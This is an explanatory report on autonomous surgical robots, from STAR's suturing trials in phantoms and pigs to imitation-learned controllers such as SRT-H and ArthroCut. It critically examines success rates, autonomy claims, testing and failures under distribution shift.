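Accounts differ on how much help the robot had. Strickland writes that researchers intervened in about 40% of the trials and that STAR completed the rest alone. Scientific American says the robot was autonomous for 60% of the experiment. Saeidi and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that 57.8% of the *stitches* needed no adjustment. That is a much weaker result than completing 60% of the trials alone, because a join with even one adjusted stitch was not autonomous. The team's figure is probably right, and the press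 accounts probably rounded it and changed what it referred to.

### Artificial bowel in 2022

The keyhole version had a more thorough test. STAR joined five pieces of artificial bowel, and four surgeons from two Washington hospitals each joined one piece with ordinary keyhole instruments and one with da Vinci. Two of the surgeons started with the ordinary instruments and two with da Vinci. The bowel moved as if the patient were breathing, and the team pulled it out of shape three times during each join by loosening and tightening the threads that held it.

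The researchers counted *suture hesitancy*, meaning extra attempts at a stitch after the needle was first put in the wrong place. They measured consistency with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Measure | STAR | Manual keyhole | Da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 111 | 139 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
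| Average spacing | 3.05 mm | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm |
| Variation in spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average bite depth | 3.05 mm | 2.02 mm | 1.69 mm |
| Variation in bite depth | 30% | 54% | 33% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR came very close to its 3 mm targets for spacing and bite depth. It made significantly fewer extra attempts than either group of surgeons, and its spacing varied significantly less. Its bite depth was more consistent than that of surgeons doing manual keyhole surgery, but not significantly more consistent than that of surgeons using da Vinci.

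STAR's advantage in spacing depends partly on how the team measured it. The da Vinci stitches varied less in millimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.65 mm compared with 0.80 mm for STAR. STAR had a lower coefficient of variation because its average spacing was almost twice as wide. Saeidi and colleagues chose this measure because closely spaced stitches naturally vary by fewer millimetres, which is reasonable for judging how steadily someone sews. But leaks depend on the actual size of the gaps. A gap two standard deviations above average would be about 2.9 mm with da Vinci and 4.7 mm with STAR, so the da Vinci surgeons left few gaps wider than STAR's average.

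The team gave STAR a target stitch spacing of 3 mm but told the surgeons to sew as they would in a patient. A surgeon who deliberately put stitches closer together at an awkward corner would have scored as less consistent.

The number of stitches makes the comparison look larger than it was. The statistical tests treat every stitch as a separate observation, but the 111 manual keyhole stitches came from only four joins, and stitches by the same surgeon tend to resemble each other. The surgeons seem to have differed a lot, since their keyhole times had a standard deviation of 33 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for STAR. One or two slow or hesitant surgeons could have strongly affected the averages.

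STAR was significantly slower than da Vinci. Making new plans and supervising the robot added almost 20 minutes per join, and the team limited the robot's speed to keep its movements smooth and reduce the force on the keyhole ports. Without the planning and supervision, STAR would have taken about 36 minutes, still slightly longer than da Vinci.

The team didn't report leak pressures for the artificial bowel. Instead, it pumped a mixture of glycerin and water through a representative join from each group and recorded the flow with an MRI scanner. The flow was smoothest through STAR's join and most turbulent through the manual keyhole one. This suggests STAR lined up the edges well, but one join per group is too few to establish a difference.

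### Four pigs and one control

STAR then joined the small bowel of four live pigs, and a surgeon joined a fifth pig's bowel by manual keyhole surgery. After a week, the researchers removed the joins and measured the pressure each could withstand, stopping at 1.2 psi (about 62 mmHg) to preserve the tissue for examination under a microscope. They also measured the width of the opening through each join by finding the largest gauge pin that would pass through it.

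| Pig | Leak pressure | Opening | Time | Stitches | Corrections | Right first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 0.23 psi | 85% | 60 min | 24 | 4 | 83% |
| STAR 2 | 0.12 psi | 85% | 56 min | 17 | 7 | 59% |
| STAR 3 | 1.2 psi (limit) | 90% | 66 min | 24 | 11 | 54% |
| STAR 4 | 1.2 psi (limit) | 95% | 67 min | 21 | 7 | 67% |
| Surgeon | 1.2 psi (limit) | 90% | 26 min | 21 | 9 | 57% |

Saeidi and colleagues report an average leak pressure of 0.69 psi for STAR, but none of its four joins was close to that average. Two reached the limit of the test, and the other two leaked at a fifth and a tenth of that limit. The surgeon's join also reached the limit. Nobody knows how much more pressure the three joins that reached it could have withstood.

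The weak joins had no obvious effect on the animals during the week. All five pigs completed the follow-up, and healing and inflammation looked similar in the STAR and control joins. The two pigs with weak joins gained weight, while the two with strong STAR joins lost some.

Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* quotes Axel Krieger, who leads the STAR work at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that in four animals the robot produced "significantly better results than humans performing the same procedure". The pig data don't support this. The surgeon's join was at least as strong as any of STAR's, its opening was slightly wider than STAR's average of 89%, and the surgeon took less than half as long.

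STAR did better on only one of these measures, averaging 0.34 corrections per stitch compared with the surgeon's 0.43. If each correction belonged to a different stitch, a standard test of the two proportions (29 of 86 and 9 of 21) gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With only one control operation, we also can't tell how much surgeons vary. Krieger's claim better fits the phantom results, in which STAR had a significant advantage on some measures.

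Saeidi and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, where they write that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks and on the width of the opening. They explain that they used only one control, to limit the number of animals, and couldn't include da Vinci because the hospital restricted its system to human patients.

### Why stitches missed

On artificial bowel, 12 of the 20 corrections were for corner stitches, which are hard for the tool to reach, and the rest were on the front and back walls. Small errors in the plan or the tool's position caused some misses, and in other cases the needle took too shallow a bite. To correct a stitch, the operator moved the tool by an average of 3.1 mm and at most 6 mm, which is large compared with the robot's target of 3 mm between stitches.

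The live pigs caused further problems:

- The animals differed in size, so the keyhole ports weren't always in the best place for reaching the bowel.
- The bowel hung from threads through the pig's skin, which is flexible, so it moved more than it had on the test rig.
- Gas sometimes leaked from the inflated abdomen around the ports.
- Swollen bowel didn't always fit into the tool's jaw.
- The tool bent when the port pushed against it.

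In the pigs, 14 of the 29 corrections were at the corners and 15 were on the walls, so making the corners easier to reach would have eliminated only about half of them. The average correction was also larger, at 3.9 mm, with a maximum of 8.2 mm.

STAR relied on a person to notice when the needle was in the wrong place, whereas surgeons notice this and pull the needle out themselves. Each correction therefore marks an error that the robot might have left in place if it had been working alone.

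### How much of the work was its own?

In the pigs, the operator approved each firing of the needle and corrected 29 of the 86 stitches, so by a strict definition STAR placed none of them without human involvement. Krieger nevertheless told Gizmodo that STAR was the first robot to plan, adapt and carry out a surgical plan in soft tissue "without human intervention". Rivero-Moreno and colleagues give a similar impression when they describe a human who only approves the plan.

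A more useful measure is the share of stitches that needed no correction. It was 57.8% in 2016, 83% on artificial bowel in 2022 and 66% (57 of 86) in the pigs that year. The 2022 figures are based on the number of corrections, so they are slightly too low if any stitch needed more than one.

The 83% was measured in phantoms, and the improvement over 57.8% is smaller if the comparison uses the results from live pigs. However, the 2022 robot had a harder task because it operated by keyhole surgery.

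The result from the phantom, an artificial bowel, has become the best known, but it is sometimes reported misleadingly. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* says STAR can place a stitch "with 83 percent accuracy", which sounds like a measure of how close the needle came to its target. OR Manager's *Autonomous surgical robot makes strides in soft-tissue precision* (2025) reports that STAR placed nearly six stitches before it needed a correction, and mentions this alongside the robot's operations on animals. That number matches the phantom result of 118 stitches and 20 corrections, or 5.9 stitches per correction, whereas in pigs STAR placed only three stitches per correction.

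These figures also cover only the sewing. Each pig's operation took about four hours, and STAR's part took about one. The operator spent an average of 10 minutes of that hour supervising the robot and correcting its position.

### The chance of a join without corrections

An 83% success rate per stitch sounds close to full autonomy, but a join needs many stitches. If every stitch has the same probability *p* of being right first time, and the stitches are independent, the probability that all *n* of them are right is

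*P* = *p*ⁿ

The joins in two of the pigs took 24 stitches each. At an 83% rate of uncorrected stitches, STAR would complete about 1% of joins that long without a correction (0.83²⁴ ≈ 0.011). At the 66% rate from the pigs, it would complete roughly 1 in 20,000.

To have a 95% chance of completing a join without help, STAR would need

*p* = 0.95^(1/24) ≈ 0.998

or about 99.8% per stitch. That allows roughly one error in every 470 stitches. Even demonstrating such a rate would take a lot of sewing. The team would need about 1,400 stitches in a row without a correction, or nearly 60 joins, to be 95% confident that the robot had reached it. The 2022 study had 204 stitches in total.

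The calculation is only a rough guide because real stitches aren't independent. Corner stitches failed more often than others, and since every join has corners, a perfect join is less likely than the formula suggests. But some animals were easier to stitch than others, which makes a perfect join more likely, because an easy animal could have no misses while a difficult one had many. The calculation still agrees with the pig results, in which even the best join needed four corrections.

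Justin Opfermann, one of STAR's designers, told Knowable Magazine that the success rate had reached the high 90s in later trials, which the team hadn't published. That would be a big improvement. At 97% per stitch, STAR would have about a 48% chance of completing a 24-stitch join without help.

A join that needs corrections can still succeed. If the operator notices and repeats every missed stitch, the patient may be no worse off. The calculation shows only that a person would have to watch almost every operation closely.

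### Sewing blood vessels

*Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis* (Haworth, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes micro-STAR, a version of STAR that members of the team adapted for arteries. STAR's camera isn't precise enough for small vessels, and a rule of ignoring movements under 3 mm is little use on an artery 5 mm wide.

Micro-STAR instead has an optical fibre and a tiny camera attached to its suturing tool. The fibre measures depth from reflected light, a technique called optical coherence tomography. The robot moves the fibre along the artery until the signal changes from tissue to air or to the metal holder inside the vessel. It takes that point as the edge and places the needle a set distance from it. After each stitch, the holder turns the artery to bring the next stitch position under the tool. In tests, this method found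 the edge in 90% of 49 scans.

Unlike STAR, the robot also checks for missed stitches. A neural network compares pictures taken before and after the needle goes through. The team trained and tested it on 540 pairs of pictures, and it was right for 87% of the 54 pairs kept for the final test. When it detects a miss, the software prompts the user to choose whether to try again. The network makes too many errors to replace a person's check, but it does address the main gap in STAR's autonomy.

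Haworth and colleagues compared micro-STAR with three surgeons, each of whom joined five arteries removed from pigs.

| Measure | Surgeon 1 | Surgeon 2 | Surgeon 3 | Micro-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in bite depth | 35% | 42% | 34% | 33% |
| Variation in spacing | 27% | 62% | 35% | 30% |
| Loss of open area at the join | 21% | 71% | 39% | 26% |
| Leak pressure (psi) | 0.34 ± 0.13 | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.32 ± 0.23 |
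| Time per stitch | 90 s | 158 s | 176 s | 353 s |

Micro-STAR was about as good as the best surgeon at placing stitches, and its spacing was significantly more consistent than Surgeon 2's. It took at least twice as long as any of the surgeons, mostly because it had to scan for the edge and move between positions. Its average leak pressure was similar to the surgeons' but varied more from one artery to the next.

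The robot placed 90% of the stitches without human intervention. Each artery needed only eight, so by the earlier formula the chance of placing all of them without help would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Both figures cover only stitch placement. A person loaded the artery into the holder, pulled each thread through and cut it, and a graduate student tied the knots. Haworth and colleagues think inconsistent knots may have affected the leak pressures.

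The robot arm also lost its connection five times, and the team left those delays out of the reported times. Arteries slipped on the holder, which in one case made the last stitch cross the first. The tool couldn't use thread as fine as the surgeons'. Because the arteries came from dead animals, the test couldn't show whether blood would clot at the join or whether the vessel would heal.

### Does autonomy make the surgeon's skill irrelevant?

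STAR's developers argue that autonomy could make results independent of a surgeon's training, experience and performance on the day. Simon Leonard, who programmed the 2016 robot, told Medical Xpress that surgeons have a wide range of skills and that a robot "really levels the playing field". For this to be true, the robot would have to sew equally well whoever supervised it, and more consistent sewing would have to produce better joins.

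The phantom results partly support this. STAR's completion times hardly varied, and its stitch spacing had less relative variation than the surgeons'. Micro-STAR did much better on spacing than the least consistent of its three surgeons, but no better than the most consistent. Robots like these might therefore help most where surgeons have little practice at sewing. The published studies compared these robots with experienced surgeons, so they may underestimate that benefit.

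But neither study tested whether the supervisor's skill matters, which would require experts and novices to prepare the bowel and operate STAR under the same conditions. Cosendey and colleagues made a similar comparison for bone, with a trainee and two more experienced surgeons using TSolution One. With STAR, the surgeon's preparation clearly has some influence, since the team found that hard-to-position bowel led to extra attempts. The operator also has to recognise a bad stitch and decide how far to move the tool. Automating the needle may make manual dexterity less important, but these other skills still affect the result.

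How much consistent stitching reduces leaks is also uncertain. The 2016 results support a connection, since STAR's joins were more evenly sewn and more resistant to pressure. The connection is less clear in the 2022 pigs, where the join with the fewest corrections leaked at 0.23 psi and the one with the most reached the limit of the test. However, four animals are too few to reveal a pattern.

Staplers already place rows of evenly spaced staples regardless of how well the surgeon sews, but leaks still occurred in the Polish study described earlier, where surgeons stapled most of the joins. STAR could be useful where staplers don't fit or don't work well, but its developers would have to show that its joins leak less than stapled ones, not just that it sews more evenly than a surgeon.

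### Has STAR operated on a person?

In 2016, Peter Kim, a surgeon on the STAR team, said that with the right partner, some or all of the technology could reach patients within two years. Six years later, the team was still looking for a commercial partner to take the robot through development and the approvals needed for human tests, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Engineers build robot to perform surgery without a doctor* (2022). According to ASME, the robot must work faster and be able to detect and redo its own mistakes before it can be used on people.

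Micro-STAR has made some progress on detecting mistakes but none on speed. STAR has also repaired hernias in the abdominal wall of live pigs. Saeidi and colleagues cite this work from a 2020 conference and grade it at level 2.

Nothing in this published work indicates that STAR has operated on a human patient. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a recent review, still describes STAR as preclinical and judges its performance by the 2022 results from four pigs. A human trial could have started without yet appearing in the literature.

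## What changes when the robot learns the operation from examples?

STAR sews almost entirely by rules that engineers wrote. Newer research robots learn the movements from recordings of people doing the task, a method called imitation learning.

The best-known of these robots, SRT-H, clipped and cut the tubes of eight pig gallbladders without a person correcting it. In 2026, another robot removed the appendixes of three live rabbits. Robots that learn from examples can recover from mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, but their behavior is harder to predict. Both robots are research systems, and Yang and colleagues still see AI-assisted autonomy mainly as an aid to clinicians that hasn't fundamentally changed their practice.

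### From recordings to movements

A person first does the task many times, by teleoperation or with handheld instruments, while a computer records the camera images and the tools' movements. Each recorded moment gives a pair: what the camera showed, *o*ᵢ, and how the person moved next, *a*ᵢ. A neural network *f* takes an image and produces a movement. In the simplest form of training, software adjusts the network to reduce its average squared error over all *N* pairs:

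*L* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *f*(*o*ᵢ)|²

The recordings don't include the person's reasons, so a network can learn a pattern that fits the data but fails in use. For example, a network given how far the instrument's jaws are open learns that closed jaws should keep closing. Yee, Oh and colleagues, who trained the rabbit robot, therefore left this measurement out of the network's input (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026).

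The network predicts 16 movements at a time, covering 1.6 seconds. The robot carries out three of them and takes a new image, and the network predicts again. Each movement is relative to the tool's position at the start of the series, so the robot's instruments don't have to enter the body at the same point as the surgeon's did.

A network also can't use information that isn't in its input. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) describes a robot that moves a surgical camera in response to spoken instructions and bases each movement on the current image alone. It succeeded in all ten tests of three simple tasks, such as stopping, but in only eight out of ten when finding or following a tool and five out of ten when levelling the horizon. Because it didn't use earlier images, it had no record of the areas it had already searched.

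### Why small errors grow

A small error moves the tool to a position slightly different from any in the recordings. The next image is then less like the training images, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the tool can drift further. Recordings of skilled surgeons contain few mistakes and therefore few examples of how to recover from them.

Suppose each prediction has a small probability *ε* of an error that the robot can't correct. As with STAR's stitches, the chance of success falls with every step, and after *T* predictions it is (1 − *ε*)ᵀ. If the robot makes ten predictions a second and *ε* is 0.1%, it will complete a four-second task about 96% of the time, but a five-minute operation only about 5% of the time. If it learned to correct nine out of ten of these errors, *ε* would fall to 0.01% and it would complete the five-minute operation about 74% of the time. This is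 also only a rough guide, but it shows why learning to recover from errors can matter more than slightly better predictions.

Experiments show the same decline over much shorter sequences. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) tested learned controllers on three-stage tasks. On one set of tasks, a general-purpose robot model reached the target every time, picked it up in 85% of attempts and completed the final stage in 55%.

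### SRT-H and the gallbladder

According to The Robot Report, an earlier version of SRT-H learned to handle a needle, lift tissue and suture, in tasks that each lasted a few seconds. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tackled a sequence lasting several minutes. They used one network to select the next step and describe it in words, and a second to generate the movements of a da Vinci robot's arms from that description and the camera images.

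The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), explains how the robot corrects itself. The first network produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two the second network receives. To teach the corrections, the team separately recorded a person deliberately putting the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, and then showing how to recover.

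The team's public dataset, *ImitateCholec*, contains more than 18,000 recordings from 34 pig organs. The recordings total about 20 hours, so they last about four seconds on average. The dataset divides the work into 17 tasks, with an average of roughly 1,000 recordings per task.

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon exposes the duct and the artery that connect it to the body, clips both shut, cuts them and frees the gallbladder from the liver. SRT-H did only the clipping and cutting. Placing even one clip takes several coordinated movements, according to the criteria in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025). The left arm pulls on the gallbladder while the right arm places the clip applier around the duct, closes and reopens the applier, and withdraws. The left arm then relaxes its pull slightly.

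SRT-H completed the sequence on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which were used in its training. The videos show the robot correcting three kinds of error: missing the gallbladder with its gripper, overshooting the duct with the clip applier, and lining up the applier with both tubes instead of one. In each case, the first network issued a correction.

People still had to expose the two tubes before the robot could clip them. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also mentions "routine help from humans", which probably means jobs such as reloading the clip applier and swapping it for scissors.

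Eight organs are too few to establish that AI models can be reliable enough for surgical autonomy, though lead author Ji Woong Kim told The Robot Report that the work shows this. A robot with a 69% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. The organs also came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The robot still performed well when the team imitated blood with red dye, which was absent from the training images, but this test doesn't show whether it could cope with continuing bleeding.

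### A learned controller in live rabbits

Yee and colleagues recorded the movements of a surgeon's ordinary handheld instruments instead of those of a teleoperated robot. A small sensor unit on each instrument's shaft measured its angle and depth, and another sensor on the handle measured how far the jaws were open. They collected 849 usable recordings from four live rabbits, totaling a little over two hours.

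The team then used two robot arms on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. In three rabbits, the robot gripped the appendix, lifted it, brought in the second instrument and cut with electric current, without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a programmed limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the learned controller could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

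Learned controllers had been tested on a live animal before. Yee and colleagues cite a system by Long and colleagues that learned by trial and error in simulation, then held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips. Those were assistive tasks, and the robot didn't cut with electric current.

The surgeon had to select each stage of the rabbit operation with a key, because the separate network meant to recognise the four stages from video matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing. A similar network can work much better on images that resemble its training data. In *SutureBot* (2025), one predicted the next suturing task correctly in 88.73% of recorded cases, and the robot performed about as well with it as with a human giving the instructions.

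Programmed safeguards limited when the learned controller could turn on the electric current. The controller had to request it twice in a row, with a strong enough signal and the cutting jaws closed, and the surgeon's team had to have armed the system and released a separate lock. In the three completed operations, the jaws were closed whenever the current was on. This result is encouraging, but it covers only 10.8 seconds of cutting on a single day.

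### Learning to see the kidney, with a programmed plan

A robot can also learn to interpret the tissue while following programmed rules for the cuts. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* to remove tumours from artificial kidneys. The surgeon has to remove the tumour with a layer of healthy tissue around it, called the margin, which hides the tumour once the cut goes deep.

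The robot's depth camera measures only the visible surface. An *occupancy network* uses this surface to label any point in space, including points inside the organ, as kidney, margin or tumour. The team trained it entirely in simulation. Software used one patient's CT scan to produce about 10,000 versions of the kidney at different stages of cutting and stretching, which gave the network 50,000 training examples for the deep cuts. Each patient needs a newly trained network.

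The rest of the robot's control is a programmed sequence of 15 states. The robot images the kidney, applies the network, plans a cut and displays the plan. If the supervisor approves, one arm cuts while the other pulls the tumour back with a suction cup. The robot then takes a new image and plans the next cut, about 3 mm further on.

The team compared this robot with a surgeon and with a version that took only one image, at the start. The single-image version treated the tumour as a rigid object that moved with the suction cup, much as a bone-milling robot treats bone as rigid.

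| Measure | New image before each cut | One image at the start | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours removed without cutting into them | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average margin | 6.4 mm | 3.8 mm | 4.3 mm |
| Thinnest part of margin, on average | 2.2 mm | Not measurable | 0.6 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Average time | 12 min | 6.5 min | 3.8 min |

The robot that relied on a single image cut into three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth attempt because the two tools came too close together. The tissue stretched as soon as the suction cup pulled on it, so the original measurements were no longer accurate. Repeated imaging solved this problem in the phantoms.

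The surgeon was three times as fast as the robot and preserved more healthy tissue. Part of the difference in tissue arose because the robot was instructed to aim for a 6 mm margin, while the surgeon chose a margin as for a real patient. The robot also needed more help than the word "autonomous" suggests. Over 77 cuts, the supervisor asked for 20 new plans, and a person had to reattach the suction cup three times. The hydrogel kidneys didn't bleed, and Kilmer and colleagues' robot had no way to handle bleeding.

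### ArthroCut and the knee

Learned control is harder to justify for bone, because registration already lets a programmed robot apply an exact plan to the patient. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArthroCut* that existing knee robots cannot adapt when conditions change during surgery because their plans are fixed. They trained a large vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on recordings of 21 knee replacements that surgeons performed with a commercial robot.

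The model receives the patient's scans, live camera images, the tracked positions of the bones and tool, and the state of the robot's joints. It outputs short text commands to move, align or cut, with numerical values from a fixed set. A programmed filter blocks invalid commands, such as a command to cut before the tool is aligned.

Lu and colleagues tested the robot seven times on a knee prosthesis and artificial bone, with six cuts in each test. Four of the cuts succeeded every time. The cut across the top of the shin bone and one of the angled cuts at the back of the thigh bone each succeeded in four of the seven tests. The paper's headline success rate of 86% is the average over the six cuts. A knee replacement needs all six to succeed, which can have happened in at most four of the seven tests (57%).

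The live, time-aligned data from surgery made the biggest difference. The success rate was 12% with the scans but without the live data, 68% with the live data alone and 86% with both. But the tests had no soft tissue or blood, so they provide little evidence that the robot can adapt to the conditions that are meant to justify using a learned model.

ArthroCut has yet to show that it cuts bone more accurately than a programmed robot. Its results counted as successful if they deviated from the planned surface by an average of up to 1.5 mm, whereas the errors that Cosendey and colleagues measured for TSolution One on model knees were mostly below 0.8 mm. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured error differently.

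### Adapting to new tissue

A learned controller can respond to many more variations than an engineer could list in advance, if its training data prepare it for them. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training controllers to pick up a needle from a practice pad, then trying them on other surfaces. The results below are for one type of network, with 20 attempts in each setting.

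| Training data | Practice pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 recordings on the pad | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 recordings on the pad | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 on the pad and 500 surgical videos | 17 | 10 | 4 |

With the same needle and the same task, a change of background made the robot fail almost every time. Engineers call such a difference between training and use *distribution shift*. Adding videos of real operations helped, but doubling the number of recordings on the pad didn't.

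Ordinary surgical videos don't record how the tools moved, so Chen and colleagues estimated the movement with software that fit a 3D model of the tool to each frame. The estimated needle-driver positions were off by an average of 6.3 mm but still useful. When the team replaced the estimated movements with zeros, most of the videos' benefit disappeared, so the robot was learning from the movements as well as the look of the tissue.

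Programmed robots have a similar weakness, because their rules also rest on assumptions about the tissue. The single-image kidney robot failed when the tumour stretched, but an engineer could identify the faulty assumption and change it. The usual remedy for a learned controller is to train it on more varied data, but it may not be obvious which variation is missing.

### Inspecting a decision before the robot acts

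Unlike STAR's software, a network that turns images directly into movements doesn't produce a plan for a surgeon to approve. Surgeons also can't get a usable explanation of its movements from its millions of adjustable values.

Several of the new systems therefore add a stage that people can check. SRT-H's instructions are in plain language, so a surgeon can tell which task the robot is about to attempt and can replace the instruction. But the instructions don't specify the path, which the second network generates. ArthroCut's commands include numbers, and Kilmer and colleagues display both the estimated anatomy and the planned cut. The supervisor requested a new plan 20 times, partly because they noticed that the estimated anatomy didn't match the real kidney.

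In *SurgAM*, Song, Long and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler picture, a map of the areas in an image where a robot could suitably apply suction, place a clip or pull on tissue. They tested the network that produces the map on lung and prostate phantoms. A surgeon could reject a badly placed target before the robot moved, although the map wouldn't show why the network had chosen it.

These displays also make a learned robot more predictable, but only to the extent that its programmed parts enforce what the displays show. ArthroCut's filter can guarantee that no cut command comes before a valid alignment, but not that the model will choose the best allowed cut.

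### Retesting after an update

If engineers changed STAR's 3 mm limit for tissue movement to 2 mm, they could find the functions that use that number and focus their tests on those. Retraining a network, however, can change its response to any image. New recordings that teach a robot to grip slippery tissue might also alter how it approaches a duct, so engineers would have to retest tasks they hadn't meant to change.

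A lower prediction error on recorded data doesn't show that a new version of a controller is safer. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their controller in simulation, adjusting more and more of a pretrained image network. The average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which the robot pushed an instrument more than 10 mm out of line with its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Each percentage comes from only 16 runs, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance.

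Simulation can make repeated testing cheaper, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* uses a learned model as the simulator. Such a simulator can produce physically impossible events, and human graders are instructed to count a run as a failure if one of these events affects the result. A team that relied on the simulator would therefore have to test it as well as the robot.

*EndoRSI* (2026) describes a physical alternative for a robot that steers an endoscope through the windpipe. The team froze different generations of its controller and had each make seven attempts in each of three pig windpipes, then repeated the comparison on three new windpipes. It treated the windpipes rather than the attempts as independent samples, which avoids the problem with STAR's stitch counts. But comparisons using only three windpipes at a time can reveal only large differences between generations.

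The kidney robot is also harder to test because it needs a new network for every patient. Tests on earlier patients can check the training method, but they can't directly check the network that will guide the next operation.

### Which parts should a robot learn?

The case for learned control is strongest where tissue varies too much for written rules and the robot can retry a failed action. Kim and colleagues argue that rule-based methods struggle with long procedures on variable tissue, and the recoveries made by their robot, SRT-H, support this. STAR needed glowing markers on the bowel and a person to correct its misses, whereas SRT-H worked from ordinary camera images and corrected some of its own mistakes. Adding new recordings may also be easier than writing new rules for every operation.

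Kilmer and colleagues, by contrast, avoided a fully learned controller for removing tumours because it can't guarantee that its next action will be safe, and because robots such as SRT-H rely on detecting errors and then correcting them. A cut into a tumour may go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later, by which time cancer cells may have spread. Training a robot to recover from errors doesn't help when it can't detect or undo them, so the team requires approval before every cut.

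Both arguments can apply within one operation. A robot that misses its grip on the gallbladder can safely try again, so learned recovery is useful there, but cutting the wrong tube does immediate damage. Chen and colleagues saw controllers trained only on phantoms approach the wrong tube when they moved to real tissue. It would therefore make sense to let a robot learn how to grip and position the tissue, but require it to show the surgeon exactly where it intends to cut and wait for approval.

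## What can go wrong when the patient differs from what the robot was built for?

Engineers design and test a surgical robot on a limited set of cases, and some patients won't resemble any of them. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and it can make a robot that did well in testing fail often.

Suppose a robot fails in 1% of ordinary operations and in 50% of operations with heavy bleeding. If 1 test case in 100 involves heavy bleeding, the robot fails in 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1.5%, of test cases. At a trauma hospital where 1 patient in 5 bleeds heavily, the same robot would fail in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%, of operations.

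Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, argue that surgery is especially prone to such surprises because even routine operations bring unexpected events, unusual anatomy and changes left by earlier surgery. They doubt that AI can acquire the practical knowledge surgeons use in these situations, because surgeons can't put much of it into words. SRT-H learned to recover from missed grips, which counts against the claim that AI can't acquire any of this knowledge, but its demonstrations covered only mistakes that the team had thought to stage.

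In an unfamiliar case, a robot may rely on a programmed assumption that is no longer true, misinterpret what its sensors measure, or have no action that would help. Recent detectors catch many such failures in the laboratory, but detecting one protects the patient only if there is a safe way to stop.

### When the bone has moved

A bone-milling robot depends on its registration, but the bone inevitably moves during joint replacement, according to *Application of augmented reality and surgical robotic navigation*, a review of hip and knee systems. Tracking the bone without markers can be unreliable, particularly for rotation.

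ROBODOC cut a hole in a Korean patient's thigh bone, probably because the bone pivoted at its clamp without moving the nearby motion monitor enough to stop the robot. The robot kept milling from the old registration, so every planned cut was in the wrong place relative to the bone, and the cutter went through the outer wall. The force on the cutter may not have been unusual, because it was still cutting bone.

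The geometry explains why the monitor's position matters so much. If the bone pivots by a small angle *θ*, a monitor at distance *a* from the clamp moves by *aθ*, while the far end of the bone, at distance *L*, moves by *Lθ*. If the robot stops once the monitor has moved by *m*, the far end will already have moved by

*mL* / *a*

so halving the monitor's distance from the clamp doubles the movement that goes undetected. The surgeons' measurements on a model bone roughly fit this formula. Between 2 and 5 cm from the clamp, the monitor's distance in centimetres multiplied by the undetected movement in millimetres always came to between 75 and 79. The results at 1 cm and 6 cm don't fit, so the bone or its mounting probably also bent or slipped.

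This account of the injury is a reconstruction, but if it is right, the injury could have happened without any part of the robot malfunctioning.

### When perception is wrong but confident

Surgical cameras often produce poor images. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists shadows, reflections, fogged lenses, blood and clots among the causes. Poor images are less dangerous if the software flags the ones it can't interpret, but many neural networks can't do this.

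A network that sorts images into categories usually gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two categories, the probability of the first is

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the categories are "touching tissue" and "not touching", an image with scores of 3 and 1 gets an 88% probability of touching, even if nothing like it appeared in the training data. There is no third category for an unfamiliar image.

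Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with the robot in *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*. One arm sucks blood away from a cut in the spleen, and the other seals the tissue with a hook that carries electric current. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the probability that a tool is touching the tissue, and the robot stops lowering the tool when that probability exceeds 60%.

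The network sometimes detected contact when the tool was still in the air above a pool of blood. It was trained largely on recordings of a surgeon who approached from the side, and in those recordings a tool near a pool of blood was usually already close to the tissue. The robot lowers its tools from above, so its own movements caused the distribution shift. In a patient, a false detection of contact could leave the hook too high to seal the wound, and the bleeding would continue.

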